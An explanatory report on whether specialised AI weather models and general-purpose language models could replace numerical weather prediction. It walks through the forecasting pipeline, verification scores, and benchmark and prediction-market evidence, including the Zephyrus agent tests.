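# Can general-purpose AI models replace numerical weather prediction, and what evidence would settle it?

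## What would it mean to replace numerical weather prediction?

Modern weather forecasting is based on numerical weather prediction (NWP). A computer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every grid point. It then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat in small time steps to calculate those values hours and days ahead. The method became useful in the 1950s and 1960s, once computers were fast enough to finish a forecast in time for it to be used. *The AI revolution in weather forecasting is here* (Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung, 2025) points out that a 24-hour forecast is useless if it takes 36 hours to make.

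Since about 2022, neural networks that learn from decades of past weather, such as Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, have become serious rivals to numerical weather prediction (NWP). They produce a ten-day global forecast in about a minute, and on many measures they match or beat physics-based forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to national weather services across Europe, runs a physics-based system called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Since February 2025 it has also run an AI system, the AIFS, operationally, meaning on schedule, in real time and for actual use. People also ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for weather advice. These are general-purpose models, mostly large language models that companies built for many tasks, and although they are also called AI, they have little else in common with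 the AIFS.

"Can AI replace NWP?" is at least two questions, one for each kind of AI. It is also unclear what the AI would replace, because the grid calculation is only one of many steps in forecasting.

### One forecast, from the satellite to the warning

The first step in a forecast that starts at noon, Universal Time, is to collect measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to the IFS, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, in *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. Satellites measure radiation. Because each gas absorbs and emits at its own wavelengths, software can infer temperature and humidity from the pattern of radiation. Balloons and ground stations help calibrate the satellites.

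The model needs a value at every grid point, but even 60 million observations leave gaps, and every observation has some error. The solution is to start from an earlier forecast. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* describes how this works at noon. The six-hour forecast that started at 06:00 serves as a first guess, which is then corrected with the noon observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. If the first guess for a location is 10 degrees, a thermometer there reads 12, and the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 11. If the thermometer's typical error is half that of the first guess, the best estimate is 11.6.

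Meteorologists call the first guess the background, the step that corrects it data assimilation, and the result the analysis. ECMWF's assimilation method, in use since 1997, adjusts the background to fit observations spread over several hours while keeping the result consistent with physical laws. Without data assimilation, Modigliani and colleagues write, forecasts would soon be little better than a guess from the local climate. The background matters for the question of replacement because it comes from a physics-based model, which therefore shapes the forecast's starting point.

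Centres also run this procedure on past weather to produce a reanalysis. Most AI weather models learn from ECMWF's ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs the weather hour by hour from 1940 onwards on a grid of roughly 30 kilometres, using a 2016 version of the IFS throughout. ERA5's midnight state uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the operational analysis that live forecasts start from. In *WeatherBench 2*, a standard benchmark for AI weather models, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) warn that forecasts starting from ERA5 may therefore have an advantage over live ones. For GraphCast, the later observations reduced average error by up to 5 percent.

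The IFS runs forward from the analysis on a grid with points about 9 kilometres apart. Many processes, including cloud formation, happen at smaller scales, so its developers approximate them with simplified formulas. Rasp and colleagues report that one 15-day run takes about 52 minutes on 64 large computer nodes. Users receive the output roughly six to seven hours after the nominal start time, because the centre must first wait for observations and assimilate them. The AIFS replaces only the forward run. It starts from the same operational analysis as the IFS, and ECMWF states that it runs four times a day, forecasting out to 15 days in six-hour steps.

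The atmosphere is chaotic, and small errors in the analysis grow into large ones within days. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts, one from the best available analysis and 50 with slightly altered starting conditions and model settings, according to its *Data assimilation* page. If 17 of the 51 bring heavy rain to a town, the raw probability of heavy rain there is one in three. Estimates cited by Rasp and colleagues put the ultimate limit for predicting mid-latitude weather at about 15 days and the practical limit, as of 2023, at about 10. Better models would close roughly half of that five-day gap and better starting conditions the other half, so even a perfect replacement for the model run would add only about two and a half days.

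The next step is statistical correction. A model may run two degrees too warm in a particular valley every winter. A weather service can measure that error by comparing past forecasts with the valley's thermometer, then subtract it from new forecasts. Lai (2025) reports in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* that the Hong Kong Observatory makes this kind of correction to the output of the AI models it runs.

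A forecaster then reviews the model's output. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* tells forecasters to question the model rather than follow it. For example, data assimilation rejects observations that contradict the background forecast too strongly, which can discard useful buoy readings near a hurricane. In Hong Kong, forecasters compare several physics-based and AI models, weigh each by its past performance and by how well it fits the latest observations, and adjust for local terrain.

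The last step is the warning. New model runs arrive every 6 or 12 hours, and between runs the forecaster watches the weather and amends the forecast when the two differ. For this reason, *Numerical weather and wave forecasts*, from the Icelandic road administration (Vegagerðin), advises people to check model output against the official forecast. Warnings also depend on choices that no equation settles, such as how likely a flood must be before a town is warned.

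### Which model can do which step

| Step | Physics-based model | Specialised AI weather model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the atmosphere | No | No | No |
| Data assimilation | Yes, the standard method | Some newer systems do it; most start from a physics-based analysis | No, but it can help write the software |
| Computing the future state of the whole atmosphere | Yes, in about an hour on many computers | Yes, in about a minute on one chip | No, but it can start another model and read the output |
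| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No, as above |
| Statistical correction | Needs separate software | Needs separate software, often another neural network | Can write and run the software |
| Comparing forecasts and explaining them | No | No | Can draft |
| Writing the bulletin or warning | No | No | Can draft |
| Taking responsibility for it | No | No | No |

Specialised AI weather models and general-purpose language models work at opposite ends of the forecasting process. A specialised model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts a later state. A global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart has about a million points at each level, with several quantities at each point, and a language model that produces text a word at a time is unsuited to filling it in. Whether a language model can make a decent guess at tomorrow's weather in one town is a separate question.

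Language models are better suited to writing forecasts than to computing them. *The promising potential of vision language models for the generation of textual weather forecasts* (Steele, Orus and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's models on writing the Shipping Forecast, the British bulletin that describes conditions in 31 sea areas in a rigid format. The better of two approaches scored 62 percent on a test that counted only exact matches with the meteorologists' wording. Every wind speed in those bulletins came from the Met Office's existing forecasts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a language-model agent that writes forecast discussions, was given the weather that actually followed, taken from ERA5, so that its analysis and writing could be tested separately from forecast errors. Neither experiment tested whether a model can predict the weather, so good results show only that it can describe a forecast.

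Earth scientists also apply "general-purpose" to models that have nothing to do with chat, most often Microsoft's Aurora. *FlowDA* (2026) describes what Aurora learns as a "general-purpose Earth-system representation". According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, Aurora learned from a mixture of reanalyses, operational forecasts, climate simulations and air-composition data. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora's developers adapted it, with modest further training, to air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. The *FlowDA* team adapted it to data assimilation. The term is fair within Earth science, but Aurora cannot read or write text, so it belongs with the specialised weather models when comparing AI with NWP. In its developers' experiments, it also still started from the output of a traditional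 data assimilation system.

### How meteorologists score a forecast

Most claims that one system beats another rest on a handful of scores. The commonest is the root mean square error, RMSE. Square each miss, average the squares, take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{(f_1-o_1)^2+(f_2-o_2)^2+\dots+(f_n-o_n)^2}{n}}$$

where $f_1$ is the first forecast, $o_1$ the observation that matches it, and $n$ the number of such pairs. The online guide *Forecast verification* works through ten days of temperature forecasts. The average miss is 2.8 degrees and the RMSE 3.2. The gap comes mainly from the first day, when the forecast was 5 degrees and the thermometer showed −1. That one miss supplies 36 of the 100 squared degrees in the total.

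Because RMSE squares errors, it can give the best score to a temperature that will not occur. Suppose a cold front is as likely as not to arrive by afternoon, so the temperature will be either 18 or 22 degrees. A forecast of 20 will be off by 2 either way, for an RMSE of 2. A forecast of 18 will be exactly right half the time and off by 4 otherwise, for an RMSE of 2.8.

An RMSE of 3.2 degrees is hard to interpret on its own, so meteorologists compare forecasts with two baselines that require no skill. Persistence assumes that tomorrow will be like today. Climatology gives the long-term average for the place and date; in *WeatherBench 2* that is the ERA5 mean over 1990 to 2019 for each grid point and time of day, smoothed over neighbouring dates. In the guide's example, persistence is available from the second day onwards, and climatology predicts 14 degrees. Over those nine days, the real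 forecast has an RMSE of 2.7 degrees, compared with 5.3 for persistence and 5.6 for climatology. The forecast has skill because it beats both. Even good models gradually lose their advantage over climatology at long lead times (further ahead), and a forecast that cannot beat climatology is not worth running.

None of this deals with probabilities. For an ensemble, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which takes the members' average distance from the observation and subtracts half their average distance from one another:

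$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|+\dots+|x_M-y|}{M}-\frac{D}{M^2}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the $M$ members, $y$ is the observation, and $D$ is the sum of the distances between members, counting each pair once. Lower scores are better. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the size of the error.

In the cold front example, an ensemble has two members, 18 and 22 degrees, and a single forecast gives 20. If the afternoon reaches 22, the members miss by 4 and 0, an average of 2. The two members are 4 degrees apart, so the second term is 4/4 = 1, and subtracting it gives the ensemble a score of 1. The single forecast scores 2. If the front stalls and the afternoon reaches 20, both members miss by 2 and the ensemble again scores 1, but the single forecast scores 0. One afternoon can't show which forecast is better. Over many afternoons of this kind, the single forecast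 scores better only if the temperature is 20 more than half the time. In general, a forecaster gets the best expected CRPS by stating the true probabilities.

ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a memorandum of December 2025, shows that scoring each day separately can hide errors in how a forecast evolves over time. It uses an invented river and eleven forecasts of its flow over ten days. Each forecast is a plausible flood, and they roughly agree on the total volume but disagree about the day of the peak. The memo then re-sorts the same numbers so that one "member" has the highest value for every day, another the second highest, and so on. The CRPS for each day stays the same. But when scored on total flow over the ten days, the real ensemble gets 127 cubic metres per second and the re-sorted one 438, where lower is better. The daily score misses this difference, which would matter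 to anyone running a dam.

Probability forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the occasions when they give a 30 percent chance of rain. Good forecasts must be calibrated, but calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. In the verification guide's made-up year, it rained on 105 days out of 365. A forecaster who gave a 29 percent chance of rain every morning that year would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet. Good probability forecasts must also differ from day to day, and move towards 0 or 100 percent when the situation allows.

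### Four claims that share one word

The claim that AI can replace numerical weather prediction can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

The mildest claim is that AI gives a better average forecast, meaning a lower RMSE or CRPS over the whole globe and a whole year. This claim is the easiest to test and the best supported. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of ECMWF and of the Norwegian and Swiss weather services, write in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that machine learning often gives better medium-range predictions but still delivers far fewer quantities, at coarser resolution in space and time. An average score compares only the quantities that both systems predict, so a better score on temperature and pressure doesn't settle what happens to users who need a quantity that the AI model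 does not produce.

A much stronger claim is that AI gives a better forecast in every situation that matters. Average scores can't establish this because they mostly reflect ordinary days. In the guide's rainy year, a forecaster who said "dry" every day would have been right 71 percent of the time. For an event that happens three days a year, a forecaster who always said it wouldn't happen would be right 99 percent of the time. The only way to check the claim is to score the dangerous cases separately, counting the events a system caught, the ones it missed and its false alarms, and there are never many such cases. The most serious known weakness of AI weather models is in these cases. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that AI models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes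 unlike anything in their training data.

Someone may instead mean that AI can run with no physics-based model behind it, which a system could do while forecasting badly. In the weak version of this claim, the system needs no outside NWP product once it is in service. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) meets this version by making its own analysis from satellite and station data. The strong version would also exclude physics-based models from the training data, and Beucler and colleagues argue that even systems built to learn from observations rely on observational products with physical modelling inside them. The AIFS meets neither version, because it needs an analysis from ECMWF's physics-based assimilation to start each forecast. Dueben and colleagues point out that data assimilation also checks the quality of observations, corrects their biases and estimates uncertainty. A replacement would need some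 other way to do these things.

The remaining claim is that an AI system is fit to issue warnings, which takes more than accuracy. Dueben and colleagues list what operational production requires, including round-the-clock continuity, predictable delivery times, auditable records, and a fallback when something breaks. Somebody must also take responsibility for what a warning says. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind, might threaten the coast. Bittle (2026) reports the incident in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, citing Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, who heard of it from a meteorologist. The graphic was wrong and already public, and a lower RMSE would not have prevented the mistake.

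The IFS would fail this last test too. ECMWF passes its output to national weather services, which add local observations and their own judgement before anything reaches the public, so a physics-based model has never issued a warning on its own. It would be unfair to count an AI model's failure on this test as evidence in favour of physics-based models. The fair comparison is between two complete weather services that differ only in the models their forecasters use.

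## Can a language model forecast the weather by itself?

A chatbot can answer a question about tomorrow's weather by looking up an official forecast and repeating it, or by working out a prediction from its training and any measurements the user supplies. Only the second is forecasting, and many tests of language models mix the two. Predicting the whole atmosphere also involves different obstacles from predicting one town's temperature.

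### Writing out the atmosphere as text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or groups of digits. To forecast the global weather from text, it would first need the present state of the atmosphere as a string of tokens. A quarter-degree grid has 721 rows of latitude and 1,440 columns of longitude. Suppose each point carries 84 numbers, made up of six quantities such as temperature and wind at each of 13 heights, plus six more at the surface:

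$$721 \times 1440 \times 84 = 87{,}212{,}160$$

The grid uses about 87 million numbers to describe the weather at a single moment. Since 2025, several companies have sold models with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Even if each number took only one token, the grid would fill that window about 87 times.

In practice, a number usually takes more than one token. In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues explain that ordinary tokenisers suit words and can split two similar numbers differently, which hides how close they are. One remedy is to put a space between digits so that each digit becomes its own token. With three digits and a separator per value, the grid takes about 350 million tokens.

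Writing the output is a worse problem than reading the input. At 100 numbers a second, a language model would need ten days to write out the state of the atmosphere six hours from now. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps has 40 such states, so it would take 400 days.

A coarser grid is only a partial solution. A 1.5-degree grid still has 2.4 million numbers, too many to fit in a language model's context window. A grid of about 5.6 degrees has 172,000, which would fit, but neighbouring points near the equator are then some 600 kilometres apart, and a hurricane can fall between them. Specialised weather models can handle the full grid because they read the numbers as an array and compute the whole next state at once, so the obstacle for a language model is the text format.

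### Forecasting for one town

For one town, the input shrinks to a few hundred numbers and fits easily, but the town's past readings contain only part of the information needed for a forecast. A wind of 10 metres per second carries air about 860 kilometres in a day, so the air that will be over the town tomorrow may be several hundred kilometres from its thermometer today. Local readings do show the daily cycle, the season and whether the week is unusually warm, which is enough for a fair guess a few hours ahead. After a few days, they give little more than the climatological average.

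A language model without any recent readings has even less information to forecast from. In an early test, *Exploring Large Language Models for Climate Forecasting*, Wang and Karimi (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to forecast rainfall in 15 US cities as if the date were 30 September 2023. They asked for daily figures for the next 15 days and monthly figures for the next 12 months, without giving the model an official forecast. Its monthly figures had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the past 30 years, so it was mostly reproducing the historical average.

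Wang and Karimi then gave GPT-4o the output of a small neural network they had trained on each city's temperature and rainfall. GPT-4o's average 15-day error fell only from 0.23 to 0.20, although the network's own error was 0.06. In Atlanta, the network predicted a wet spell on 11 and 12 October, with values of 0.5 to 0.6, but GPT-4o lowered them to between 0.1 and 0.2, near the long-term average.

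The network's score looks too good. It had only local readings up to 30 September, yet it predicted a two-day wet spell eleven days later, about as far ahead as the best global models can usefully forecast. Luck or a flaw in the set-up seems likelier than skill, and one 15-day period can't rule out either. In tests on past weather, the answers may also have leaked into the training data, a problem discussed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The comparison with the network is therefore weak evidence. The finding that GPT-4o stayed close to the average is more believable, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the days in question minimises expected RMSE by predicting the average.

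### Weather questions in forecasting tournaments

Newer models have been tested on weather questions mainly in general forecasting contests. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Its weather questions all follow one template. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the contest, gives an example that asks how likely it is that the average temperature in Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. The later dates run from one week to ten years ahead.

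Models on the contest's Baseline leaderboard can't consult an official forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that these models have no tools and are given a recent temperature, usually about ten days old by the deadline. Developers who enter the Tournament leaderboard may add web search, so their systems could find an official forecast.

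Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent on models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but did not use a language model for the temperature questions because its reasoning did not improve on simple counting. For example, the average temperature at Mont-de-Marsan, in south-western France, was 11.7 degrees on 26 October 2025. To estimate the probability that 24 January would be warmer, the program collects every temperature within ten days of 24 January in about 14 earlier years, which gives about 270 values. If 40 of them exceed 11.7, the forecast is (40 + 1)/(270 + 2), or 15 percent. The added 1 and 2 keep the forecast from ever reaching 0 or 100 percent.

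Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the index turns it into a scale on which higher is better:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50, and a forecast based on counts from past years scored 59.1. Cassi, a rival AI system with web search, scored 51.0, barely better than always saying 50 percent, even though it could have looked for an official forecast.

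This is weak evidence about weather skill in either direction. Murphy's sample had 40 questions, with outcomes one week, one month and three months ahead. Only the one-week outcomes are within the range where any weather model has skill, so the climate record was the best available guide for roughly two thirds of the outcomes. Temperatures at the French stations also rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.93, so the 40 questions provide far fewer than 40 independent tests. Murphy expects the next improvement to come from adding short-term weather forecasts, which the agent did not use.

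Prediction markets provide a test closer to everyday forecasting. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, people trade contracts on the next day's high temperature in several cities, and the prices imply a forecast. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared five years of prices in seven cities with the public forecasts available at the same hour. An hour after trading opened on the day before, the market's RMSE was 2.44 degrees Fahrenheit. The best public forecast, the US National Weather Service's statistical blend of many models, had an RMSE of 2.70, and the Weather Service's human-edited forecast had 2.83. Traders can read all of these forecasts before they bet. A chatbot with no forecasting ability could score 2.70 by copying the blend, so a model needs a lower error than that to show forecasting skill of its own.

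In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi between January and March 2026. The models could search the web, so they could look up official forecasts. Weather contracts, such as those on the high temperature in New York or snowfall in Washington, made up 71 to 97 percent of the positions each model held to settlement. All six lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent.

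The models won between 15.8 and 53.3 percent of their weather bets, but a model with a low win rate can still have good judgement, because a contract that costs 20 cents and pays a dollar breaks even if it wins one time in five. The losses also include bets on other subjects and trading costs, and the models sold most positions early. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5 percent on 6 February, after 17 days of correct calls on weather and financial markets, but five days later it lost 9 percent in one session when several related bets failed together. The experiment shows that access to the official forecast gave none of the models a lasting edge over a crowd with the same access, but not how many degrees their temperature forecasts were off by.

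Results look better when the official forecast is in the prompt. In *Tomorrow's NYC High, Priced*, Hari (2026) gave eight AI models the Weather Service's live observations and hourly forecast for New York and asked for the probability of each temperature band. Hari's site, which covers betting, reports that models come closest to the market on weather. They may mostly be copying what the prompt gives them. Bastani and colleagues found that when ForecastBench supplied market prices with its questions, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

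Prophet Arena, another contest built on Kalshi's markets, can add little evidence about weather forecasting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) analyses a sample in which 76 percent of the events were sports, 8 percent entertainment and 7 percent politics. Weather made up at most 9 percent, so it could barely affect the rankings, whatever forecasts the models could read.

### General models for series of numbers

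If text is the obstacle, a general model that works directly with numbers might do better. Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on huge collections of measurements from many fields, including finance, retail and weather. They are general-purpose, though they can't hold a conversation. Given the recent history of a quantity, they predict its next values. Researchers call a forecast zero-shot when the model wasn't trained on the data in question.

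Electricity demand and the output of wind and solar plants closely follow the weather. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five such models on day-ahead forecasts for the Texas grid. The models received only past values of the series, with no weather forecast. Their zero-shot errors ranged from 7.77 to 14.03 percent of the peak value, which Za'ter and Hodge judge far too high for running a grid. The table compares the best and worst of the five with two networks trained only on Texas data.

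| Model | Training on Texas data | Solar | Wind | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | None | 9.25% | 8.73% | 7.77% |
| TimesFM | One year | 3.71% | 3.84% | 2.82% |
| Tiny Time Mixer | None | 14.03% | 12.14% | 12.25% |
| Tiny Time Mixer | One year | 4.71% | 4.86% | 3.10% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | One year, from scratch | 3.91% | 4.08% | 3.18% |
| LSTM, an older design | One year, from scratch | 6.71% | 6.85% | 3.76% |

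A year of local data cut TimesFM's error by more than half. With that much data, a network trained from scratch was nearly as good, so broad training helped most where local data were scarce. The dataset also includes day-ahead power forecasts derived from ECMWF's ensemble, but Za'ter and Hodge compared the models with other neural networks, not with those forecasts. Their results therefore don't show how a general model's accuracy compares with that of a forecast based on NWP.

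Other tests use weather measurements themselves. *WxFM-XL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on stations in Hunan province, in France and around the world, with 96 hours of history as input. For Hunan temperatures 24 hours ahead, a general model called Timer had a mean squared error of 5.28 with no local training, compared with 5.89 to 8.56 for four networks trained from scratch on the stations. One of the four beat Timer on wind. Adding a small module that let stations share information reduced the error of another general model, Sundial, from 5.78 to 5.06, which fits the point that a place's weather tomorrow depends on conditions elsewhere today. Again, the comparison did not include an operational forecast.

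The advantage is also short-lived when a model has only one site's history. In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of In-Situ Soil Moisture and Temperature* (2026), a small pilot, TimesFM gave useful forecasts for up to a day after the last reading, but seasonal and climatological averages did better beyond that.

### Would newer models or another input format change the result?

In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues list the specialised systems GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora as the standard for weather and report that no system built on a language model had beaten them on the main forecast targets. It remains unclear whether one could, since few people have tried with the strongest models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Google and OpenAI have already replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. None of the tests above measured a 2026 frontier model's error in degrees without access to official forecasts.

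A better language model would probably make better forecasts for a single town. Before computers, meteorologists made useful forecasts by hand from maps of pressure and wind, and a strong model with readings from a few hundred surrounding stations might well do the same for tomorrow's weather. But it could not recover information missing from its input, however well it reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that more capable models can make worse forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 language models on the early phase of simulated epidemics, in which cases grow faster and faster before an intervention reverses the trend. The more capable models made worse probability forecasts because they raised the upper end of their range to follow the growth. They did better on series that rose in a straight line before a similar drop. Daily temperatures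 don't grow like epidemics, so the result is no reason to expect newer models to get worse at forecasting them. It might matter for floods or rapidly strengthening storms, but nobody has shown that. The paper also found that yes-or-no scoring, which ForecastBench uses for its temperature questions, hid the problem.

Pictures are the most obvious alternative to text. One quantity on the quarter-degree grid makes an image of about a million pixels, so 84 images could hold the whole state, and many current models accept images. But these models compress each image heavily, which blurs the small differences in pressure and temperature that a forecast depends on, and they would still have to write out the forecast. *SynopticBench* (2026) tests image-reading models on a narrower task, in which they receive charts of rainfall over a three-day period, along with pressure patterns and winds, and write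 the kind of discussion that US forecasters publish. The charts already show the rain, so this task also tests description rather than prediction. *Zephyrus* (2025) doesn't test unaided prediction either, because its benchmark, ZephyrusBench, is for models that work with weather data and tools.

Developers can also feed a language model blocks of measurements through a purpose-built input layer instead of writing the numbers as text. It is then hard to show that the language model contributes anything. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems of this kind, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Those tests used only numerical data, so the language model had no useful text to draw on.

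## What does a language model add when it can use weather data and tools?

A language model can write a program to process the 87 million numbers that describe the atmosphere, so the language model doesn't have to read them itself. The program can load the numbers from a file, start a specialised weather model and return a few lines of results as text. If the language model then reads those results and chooses its next action, engineers call the whole system an agent. An agent can answer forecasting questions that a language model can't answer alone, but the forecast comes from another model. The useful measurement is therefore how much the language model adds to an existing forecast.

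### How Zephyrus answers a question

Using weather data normally takes a good deal of programming. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego built an agent called Zephyrus to make such data easier for students and young scientists to use, according to UC San Diego's *New AI agent could transform how scientists study weather and climate*.

Suppose a user asks how warm Lagos will be in 42 hours. In *Zephyrus*, the prompt combines the question with a manual for the available tools and a short description of the data, which come from ERA5 at six-hour intervals on a 1.5-degree grid. Even at this resolution, each time step contains about two million numbers, but the language model receives only the names of the quantities and the time steps. It writes a Python function, which a server runs.

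The function can read the ERA5 data directly and call four other tools. One converts place names into grid points, and another gives climatological averages and extremes. The third is Stormer, a specialised AI weather model. The fourth is a simplified physics-based simulator for "what if" questions, such as how extra warmth in one region would change the weather elsewhere. Its grid points are about 3.5 degrees apart, which is too coarse to forecast tomorrow's weather in Lagos.

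For the Lagos question, the code would find the city's grid point, run Stormer forward seven six-hour steps and read off the temperature. The server returns the temperature, or an error message if the code crashed. The language model then writes more code or gives its final answer, with a limit of 20 rounds. A simpler version of Zephyrus writes one complete program and reports whatever it returns. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the code crashed at least once on 6 to 8 percent of questions, and the agent repaired every crash.

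### Scores with and without the data

The developers tested Zephyrus on ZephyrusBench, a set of 2,230 questions of 49 types. An easy one asks which continent had the highest average surface temperature at a given moment. Harder ones ask for a forecast, a list of coming disasters or a written outlook. For most questions, the developers computed the right answer by running checked code on ERA5. A temperature counts as correct if it is within 0.05 standard deviations of that answer, which would be 1 degree if temperatures in the dataset had a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

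| Language model | Text only | Agent, one program | Agent, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 56.0% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.4% | 51.2% | 44.2% |

The largest gain, 44 points for GPT-5 Mini, comes mostly from access to the data. The text-only models were given the question, the dataset's labels and an instruction not to complain about insufficient data. Reasoning alone cannot determine the temperature at a moment that the question identifies only by its position in a file, and these models got 13 to 18 percent right, roughly what guessing would achieve. On the 30 question types that the developers produced with a language model's help, many of them yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.2 got 48 percent right without data and 64 percent with it.

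The agents did best on questions that asked for a place. GPT-5.2 named the right one 90 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when it worked from text alone. Depending on the model, agents answered 76 to 91 percent of the easy questions correctly, but only 14 to 38 percent of the hard ones.

The models did worst on written reports. The benchmark splits the model's text and an expert's text into separate claims, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the two sets of claims support each other. The best average was 0.27. Scores reached 0.43 on discussions of the weather over the continental United States, short of the 0.5 that counts as correct, and every model failed completely on three-month global outlooks.

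The failure on three-month outlooks is weak evidence about the language models' ability, because a human forecaster with the same tools would have struggled too. Stormer is reliable for two weeks at most, according to the agent's prompt. The outlook had to cover rainfall, but the dataset contains no rainfall data. It also has no sea-surface temperatures, and the ocean's slow changes are the main source of skill in seasonal forecasts.

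A failure on a case from December 2003 is easier to attribute to the language model. Using data up to 06:00 on 13 December, an agent running on GPT-5.2 had to say whether extreme weather would strike in the next 42 hours. It ran the weather model Stormer and searched for the lowest pressure on the globe with winds of at least 25 metres per second. It found nothing, because the strongest wind was 21, and lowering the thresholds didn't help. It then checked whether the lowest pressure was unusual for its location, which flagged a deep low over the North Pacific. No land lay under the strong winds, so the agent tried coordinates near the storm's path until it had Alaska and Kamchatka. The right answer was a storm that affected more than 15 states in the continental US. The agent never examined that storm because its pressure was never the lowest on Earth.

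The benchmark's correct answers to these questions come from EM-DAT, a disaster database that lists events by the harm they did. Weather data alone can't identify such events, because a moderate storm over a crowded coast may do more damage than a violent one at sea. *SIREN* (2026), which describes an agent for early warnings, similarly criticises earlier benchmarks for testing scientific analysis but not the judgement of impact that a warning also requires.

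### Separating the agent's skill from the tool's

An agent's score depends on both its language model and its forecasting tool. To measure what the agent adds, give the same numerical forecast to the agent and to a simple program that just reads off the value, and compare their average errors:

$$\text{agent's contribution}=E(\text{simple program},F)-E(\text{agent},F)$$

$F$ is the same forecast in both terms, and $E$ is the average error. Suppose a program that copies Stormer's temperature forecast for a town has an average error of 2.0 degrees, and an agent that also checks the town's past readings has an average error of 1.7. The agent has added 0.3 degrees of skill. If the developers then replace Stormer with a better weather model and the agent's error falls to 1.4, that further 0.3-degree improvement comes from the new model.

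The text-only comparison above can't separate the two, because the agent gains the data, the forecaster and the other tools all at once. *Zephyrus* also reports a more useful test, in which gpt-oss-120b answered half the questions while the developers varied the forecast it could use. The ranges for Stormer cover four runs with the same set-up.

| Forecast available to the agent | Medium questions correct | Hard questions correct |
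|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 16.0% |
| Stormer | 57.7% to 62.5% | 24.3% to 37.8% |
| The weather that actually followed | 83.2% | 34.7% |

On medium questions, most of which ask for a forecast at a place or over a region, the agent's forecasting tool, Stormer, supplies most of the skill. Without Stormer, the agent correctly answered none of the questions about a future value at one location. Replacing Stormer's forecasts with perfect ones raised the score by more than 20 points, so Stormer's errors caused much of the agent's shortfall. With perfect forecasts, the agent still missed about 17 percent of the questions. These misses are mainly the agent's mistakes, because the developers' code answers nearly all of those questions correctly from the same data.

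On hard questions, a perfect forecast scored within the spread of the Stormer runs, so it made no clear difference. The limit there was the language model's ability to turn numbers into a disaster list or a report. A better language model might help with those tasks, but a better weather model wouldn't help much. The newest language model tested was GPT-5.2, and a newer one is most likely to do better on the hard questions.

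An agent can also add skill by choosing the right tool, and the evidence for this is mixed. The developers included the simulator for "what if" questions, but GPT-5.2 never called it on them. When the developers removed the simulator, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on one type of forecast question rose from 33.3 to 38.1 percent, so they suspect it had been using the simulator for short-range forecasts despite instructions to use Stormer. However, those percentages would match 7 and 8 correct answers out of 21, so the improvement may be only one more correct answer.

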